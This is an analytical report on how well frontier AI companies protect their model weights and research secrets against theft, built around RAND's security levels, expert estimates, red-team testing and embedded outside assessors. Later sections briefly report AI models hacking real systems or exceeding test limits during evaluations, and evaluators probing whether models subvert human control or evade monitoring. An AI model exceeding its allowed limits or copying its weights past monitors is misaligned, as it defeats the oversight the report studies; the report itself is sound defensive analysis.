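RAND published another report on July 20, 2026, but it covers research secrets and does not rate any company's protection of its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus on "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. They cite estimates that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year. A thief who obtains the right idea can therefore save a great deal of computing power on every later model.

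Ideas are harder to guard than weights because many of them are short. A limit on outgoing data can make stealing a model take years, but it doesn't stop an employee from explaining a training method in conversation. RAND's new scale therefore relies mainly on limiting how much any one person knows. At level 2, researchers share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, monitoring of staff for unusual behavior, and a ban on personal devices for AI research. By level 4, encryption separates the compartments so that a planted spy can reach only one of them, and level 5 includes living quarters on site.

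The new levels match the same five classes of attacker as the old ones, and 38 of the 44 attack methods come from the 2024 report. RAND expects a company to protect its weights to a suitable level first and then add the measures that protect its insights. The two levels can still differ, and in RAND's example a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

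The closest thing to a judgment about real companies is a remark that the lower levels resemble good practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". RAND described level 3 as something companies could probably start working on now. Because many of the basic measures protect weights as well as ideas, the remark mildly supports the view that most frontier companies had much of SL2 in place, but it isn't evidence that they had reached SL3.

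The remark is also tentative. Some of the report's evidence came from 20 experts whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025, 14 months before publication. They rated how feasible each attack was and how well each set of defenses would work, but did not rate how secure any company was. Four of the 20 had expertise in security leadership and only one in AI research.

RAND's report cites Dean's forecast as an example of work that tries to quantify the impact of stolen insights, which RAND chose not to do. The citation does not concern the security level he gave OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not support that estimate.

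### Plans and recommendations

Several prominent statements about security levels in this period were about what companies planned or ought to do. They are easy to confuse with ratings because they use the same scale.

In August 2025, according to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. Anthropic promised that a future standard, ASL-4, would protect weights against states, which AI Lab Watch compared to SL5. OpenAI intended to write a stricter standard later, and xAI said nothing about future security.

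Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also reserved the option to take fewer precautions if competitors did not take similar ones. OpenAI, for example, could relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change publicly and remained more protective than the rival. A plan to reach SL4 with such conditions doesn't show a company's current security level and is only weak evidence of its future level.

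Recommendations went further than the plans. AI Lab Watch thought assured safety would take SL5, but did not think even a safety-focused company should adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals would rush ahead. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposed that companies protect their riskier internal models well enough to defeat at least OC4 attackers. According to Mehta, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and should "be required to".

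According to Mehta, US officials had just revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break some of the encryption protecting banks, communications and national security information. This gave foreign intelligence services a stronger motive to break into the companies, which makes SL3 less adequate but does not lower a company's security level.

### Better security, a looser reading or different companies?

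All the assessments in this table concern present security, although the July 2026 one covers research secrets instead of weights.

| Date | Assessor | Wording | Companies | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI Lab Watch | "slightly above SL2" | OpenAI | A guess |
| August 2025 | AI Lab Watch | Claim of SL2 is "totally credible" | Google DeepMind | None |
| About May 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | "broadly equivalent" to SL3 | Frontier AI companies | None |
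| July 2026 | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | "might already be implementing" lower-level measures | Most frontier developers | None for this remark |
| December 2026 | Two unnamed people, relayed by Faisal | "at or just below" level 3 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Assessments, by RAND according to Anthropic |
| December 2026 | Rosen, relayed by Faisal | "not even fully at Rand SL-3" | OpenAI and Anthropic | Her study of both companies' practices |

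Part of the rise probably comes from a change in which companies the estimates cover. Ladish and Thiergart described most leading companies, and Thiergart added that some others seemed much lower. The December 2026 assessments cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaving out Google DeepMind, which claimed only SL2 in 2025, and xAI, whose claims AI Lab Watch did not believe, could raise the typical level even if no company improved.

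Following one company avoids this problem, and OpenAI is the best candidate. Dean put it at level 2 in December 2024, AI Lab Watch put it slightly above SL2 in August 2025, and the latest assessments put it at or just below SL3. This rise may not reflect steady progress, because the ratings come from three different assessors, the first two had little evidence, and Dean's test was stricter than RAND's. OpenAI might have been close to SL3 all along, with outsiders slow to find out.

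A looser reading of SL3 could also raise the estimate. RAND's short definition describes a system that can likely thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and the "or" makes it easy to award the level to a company that stops only the criminals. Faisal and Mehta both explained level 3 as protection against criminals and other groups without state backing, and did not mention employees. If Anthropic fully met its own standard, it would be at SL3 on that reading but not on RAND's full definition, because Anthropic's standard does not cover the insiders with the best access.

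However, Ladish also left employees out when he described SL3, and he still thought that most companies were not fully secure against well-resourced criminals. Ignoring insiders therefore can't explain why later assessors gave higher levels than he did.

The companies also improved their security. Anthropic added more than 100 controls by May 2025, and some of those it has described resemble SL3 or SL4 measures. An assessor who compares a company's controls with RAND's lists would give a higher level in 2026 than in 2024.

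An assessor who asks which attackers would fail might not raise the estimate, because attackers improved as well. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Suppose a criminal group had time for one serious attempt to steal a company's weights, with a 40 percent chance of success. The company then halves that chance to 20 percent, but AI tools let the group make three independent attempts in the same time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, so the company is more likely to lose its weights despite its better defenses.

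These numbers are invented, and AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws. But the numbers illustrate why companies estimated at "about SL3" in 2026 may have more security measures than companies estimated at "SL2 to SL3" in 2024 without being more resistant to theft. The rise in the estimate most likely reflects some real improvement, at least at Anthropic, and a narrower choice of companies.

### AI 2027's date for level 3

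Dean forecast that the leading American company would score 2.7 in December 2025 and 3.3 in December 2026. A straight line between those scores crosses 3.0 in the middle of 2026, which is also when the fictional OpenBrain reaches SL3 in the scenario. The Financial Times report came about six months later. Dean was roughly right if OpenAI and Anthropic had only just reached SL3 by then, but at least half a year too early if both were still just below it, as Rosen believed.

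His own scale is stricter, so a company that barely reaches RAND's SL3 could still be at WSL2, which makes the prediction harder to meet. Rosen was also still calling for tighter limits on employees' access in December 2026, so the weakness Dean based his original rating on probably remained.

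## How much confidence do the estimates deserve?

The estimates are more reliable in placing the leading companies below SL4, which several kinds of evidence support, than in placing them between SL2 and SL3. The narrower estimate depends on the judgment of a few people, and nobody has published a test that could show that they are wrong.

### Shared sources

Ladish, Thiergart and the December 2026 assessors all used RAND's scale, and Dean adapted it. Some of them also shared contacts and examples. Ladish had talked with Nevo and Lahav, and he and RAND both drew on the Lapsus$ break-ins. Anne Neuberger, whom RAND thanked for contributing to its 2024 report, was one of the critics who spoke to the Financial Times about OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026. If Anthropic is right that RAND carried out the latest assessments, RAND was applying its own scale.

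People who share sources tend to share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who use different sources. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.7, five estimates are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but even at 0.3, five estimates would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones.

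Someone with no inside knowledge might have guessed the same range by elimination. RAND judged SL5 impossible, SL4 depends partly on chip protections that were not yet on the market, and SL1 stops only amateurs. For a rich technology company with its own security team, that leaves SL2 and SL3. Thiergart's estimate is harder to guess this way, because she also described a few companies starting on SL4 and others at a much lower level.

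Few people know how AI companies protect their weights, and those people naturally talk to each other. An analyst who had never met any of them would be more independent but probably worse informed. Anthropic's admission that it could not yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states also supports the upper limit, because the company has an incentive to look secure. The lower limit rests more on companies' favorable accounts of themselves, such as Google's claim of SL2 protection for Gemini 2.5.

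### Four meanings of "between SL2 and SL3"

An analyst who places companies "between SL2 and SL3" could mean any of these:

- A company has everything in the SL2 benchmark and part of the SL3 benchmark.
- The analyst doesn't know whether a particular company is at SL2 or SL3.
- Some companies are at SL2 and others are at SL3.
- A company can stop the weaker OC3 attackers but not the strongest ones.

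RAND described its attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum rather than distinct groups, so a company can stop some OC3 attackers but not others. For example, it might stop four hackers with $100,000 but not ten with $1 million.

Thiergart's wording suggests partly built defenses. Ladish's estimate and the December 2026 ratings also leave room for differences between companies.

A government would need to know what "2 to 3" means before acting on the estimate. If every company meets only part of SL3, the government could require the missing measures from all of them. If some companies already meet SL3, that rule would mostly affect the others. If the analyst doesn't know which level the companies meet, the government should inspect them first.

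All four meanings put the companies below SL4, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for judging whether a capable state could steal the weights, but it matters much more for judging the risk from criminals or disloyal employees.

Analysts could remove most of the ambiguity by giving probabilities for one named company. An invented example is 5 percent for SL1, 55 percent for SL2, 38 percent for SL3 and 2 percent for SL4. Such probabilities would separate the analyst's doubt from the differences between companies, and a later audit could show how accurate they were. Ladish, Thiergart and Dean gave none. Dean's score of 2.2 looks more precise than the ranges Ladish and Thiergart gave, but it doesn't show how sure he was.

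### Experts who disagree about the scale

Two experts with complete knowledge of a company could still place it at different levels, because experts disagree about the benchmarks from SL3 upward. The experts RAND consulted agreed more about which measures belong on each list than about which ones contribute most to security. This makes a company with half of the SL3 measures hard to rate, because its security depends on whether it has the most important ones.

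For example, the experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and thought a company could adopt them without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt that work. RAND also put decoys such as fake weights on the SL3 list, but noted that many experts believe they don't work. Anthropic reports using both measures, so an expert's view of them could easily change the level that expert gives Anthropic.

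A company's level could be completely different depending on which experts are right about the top of the scale. Some of them thought the SL3 benchmark is enough to stop every attacker, in which case a company that meets it has already reached SL5 in terms of outcomes. If the most pessimistic experts are right, no company can reach SL5.

The experts agreed much more about what attackers up to OC3 can do, which is the range relevant to these estimates, than about OC4 and OC5. They also differed little about ordinary digital attacks, such as those using stolen passwords and software flaws. They generally agreed that insiders are a serious danger, but their opinions varied widely on the feasibility of bribery, extortion, planted employees, physical intrusion and attacks through suppliers. SL3 requires a company to stop both remote hackers and its own staff, and estimates of whether it can stop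 remote hackers deserve more confidence.

### What a quiet year shows

Analysts of weight security have almost no outcomes against which to check their methods. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft from a leading company barely helps to distinguish weak security from strong.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company with weak security has a 30 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and a company with strong security has a 3 percent chance. Suppose also that one theft in ten becomes public, and that an outsider initially considers weak and strong security equally likely.

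The chance of a public theft is then 3 percent a year with weak security and 0.3 percent with strong security, so the chance of a year without one is 97 percent and 99.7 percent respectively. After one such year, the outsider should put the chance of weak security at 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.997), or about 49 percent.

| What the outsider observes | Chance that security is weak |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
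| One year without a public theft | 49% |
| Five years without a public theft | 47% |
| One year without a public theft, if half of all thefts become public | 46% |
| One year without a public theft, if every theft becomes public | 42% |
| A public theft | 91% |

If the chance of weak security starts at 50 percent, it would take about 40 years without a public theft to lower it to 25 percent. Watching several companies would shorten that time, but only if they all have similar security. A single public theft would raise the chance from 50 to 91 percent.

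The share of thefts that become public is the least certain of these numbers. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also noted that most intrusions by skilled, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Criminal thefts may come to light more often, since a gang that wants a ransom has to contact its victim. But the table shows that even if half of all thefts became public, a year with no publicly known theft would be weak evidence.

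Reports of near misses would give outsiders more evidence than reports of thefts, because near misses are more common. METR (2026) disclosed two of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR saw attackers systematically probe its public systems and try, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information. If AI companies gave similar detail about failed attacks on the systems that hold their weights, outsiders could learn which defenses had stopped a real attacker.

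### Attackers improve after the estimate

AI companies' own tests showed in 2026 how capable AI had become at hacking. An unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found cases where its models' activity exceeded a test's intended limits. SecurityWeek reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all hacked real systems during such evaluations.

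Some of these tests deliberately use models with weaker safeguards, as OpenAI pointed out, so they are better evidence of what models can do than of what a criminal can get from a public model. But if criminals gain access to comparable abilities, an estimate from 2024 will overstate how well the same defenses work.

If AI halved the cost of an attack every six months (an invented rate), an attack that cost the full OC3 budget of $1 million in February 2024, when Ladish gave his estimate, would cost about $20,000 by December 2026, twice the OC2 budget. The hundredfold gap would close in about three years and four months. If costs halved once a year instead, it would take more than six and a half years.

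Cost is also an imperfect guide to who can carry out an attack. RAND gave the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has it can use it again for much less. A criminal group that has already built good AI hacking agents could also reuse them for much less.

Some security measures lose their value faster than others. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, companies should install critical security updates within two days on personal devices and within seven days on the systems that serve customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimated that in 2026 a confirmed exploit for a newly discovered flaw took only 10 hours to appear. A company that received the update as soon as someone discovered the flaw could follow RAND's rule and still leave a laptop exposed for 38 hours and a server for 158.

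A hardware limit on outgoing data should stay effective for longer, because an attacker's skill can't increase a cable's bandwidth. Defenders can use AI too, and SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI expects AI models will have to run most of its security operations. Nobody has shown whether attackers or defenders have gained more from AI overall, so an estimate of which attackers a company can stop becomes unreliable much sooner than a list of the measures it has in place.

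### What a test of a security level would need

The most direct test is to hire a red team, specialists who imitate attackers, to try to steal the weights. RAND asks for one at SL3, with substantial funding and any access it needs to test other parts of the system. For SL4, RAND adds software that sits beside the weights and repeatedly tries to copy itself outside the system, and human testers who start from the machine that stores the weights and look for ways to get data out.

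One failed attempt by a red team is weak evidence that a company's defenses work. Defenses that fail half the time still have an even chance of passing a single test. The number of tests needed depends on what "can likely thwart" means, which RAND did not specify.

| The company stops at least | Independent failed attempts needed for 95 percent confidence | Cost at the full OC3 budget |
|---|---|---|
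| 50% of attacks | 5 | $5 million |
| 80% of attacks | 14 | $14 million |
| 95% of attacks, as in Dean's definition of WSL3 | 59 | $59 million |

The last figure follows because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 5 percent. Running 59 attacks of several months each would be impractical, and the attacks would not be fully independent, because the company would fix weaknesses along the way. Testing each security layer separately takes less work. If two layers each stop 80 percent of attacks and fail independently, together they stop 96 percent.

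Red teams also cannot measure how many employees would be willing to steal the weights, though testers with an employee's login can find out what a dishonest employee could take. An assessor has to judge employees' willingness from the number of people with access and how the company screens them.

An audit would have to cover more than the systems a red team attacks, since an overlooked copy of the weights can lower a company's security level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, with secure access to confidential information, and includes model theft among the risks they should cover. It defines four levels of assurance, which describe how far readers can trust an audit rather than how secure the company is, and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth level, auditors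 could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a good audit today would therefore depend partly on what the company chose to tell the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues also warned that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They wanted each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. For weight security, an auditor might find that a company met SL3 on a certain date at the data centers it was using then. That finding would expire if the company moved the weights to a new cloud provider.

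Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that talk of auditing was premature because companies do not make standardized claims an auditor could confirm or refute. That objection concerned the danger of losing control of AI, and it is weaker for weight security because RAND's benchmarks contain many claims an auditor can check, such as whether more than 20 people can copy the weights. The outcome levels would be harder to audit until someone attaches a percentage to "likely".

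### What the embedded assessors cover

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had described a similar role for a team from the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

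| Company | Assessor | Announced task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Test models' behavior, alignment and safeguards |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Investigate whether models try to subvert human control |
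| OpenAI | Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study models' inner workings to monitor and debug training |

None of these tasks tests whether a thief could take the weights. Accenture's "red-teaming" will involve provoking models into bad behavior, not breaking into the company's network. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, all about models that might undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behavior such as deception. METR's planned work on OpenAI's monitoring, described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), comes a little closer. If monitors miss what an AI agent does with an employee's permissions, they might also miss an agent that copies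 weights.

METR's role at Anthropic is the most promising for weight security because it is broad. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR could in principle use this access to examine who can reach the weights, though it would probably need to add experienced hackers to judge whether the defenses work.

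METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how much outsiders would learn from a similar assessment of weight security. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This arrangement would suit security fairly well, since METR could publish a security level without listing the weaknesses a thief would want to know. Readers would have to trust METR's judgment, although METR would have seen the systems itself.

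OpenAI's terms are tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. That rule would seriously hinder an auditor of weight security, because employees are often the best source on which controls their colleagues bypass.

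Attackers can also reach the weights through assessors with deep access. OpenAI may give its assessors access to model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), though the assessors work in a secure environment on its premises. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires suppliers who could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the company itself. The attacks on METR in 2026 show that this requirement matters for assessors too.
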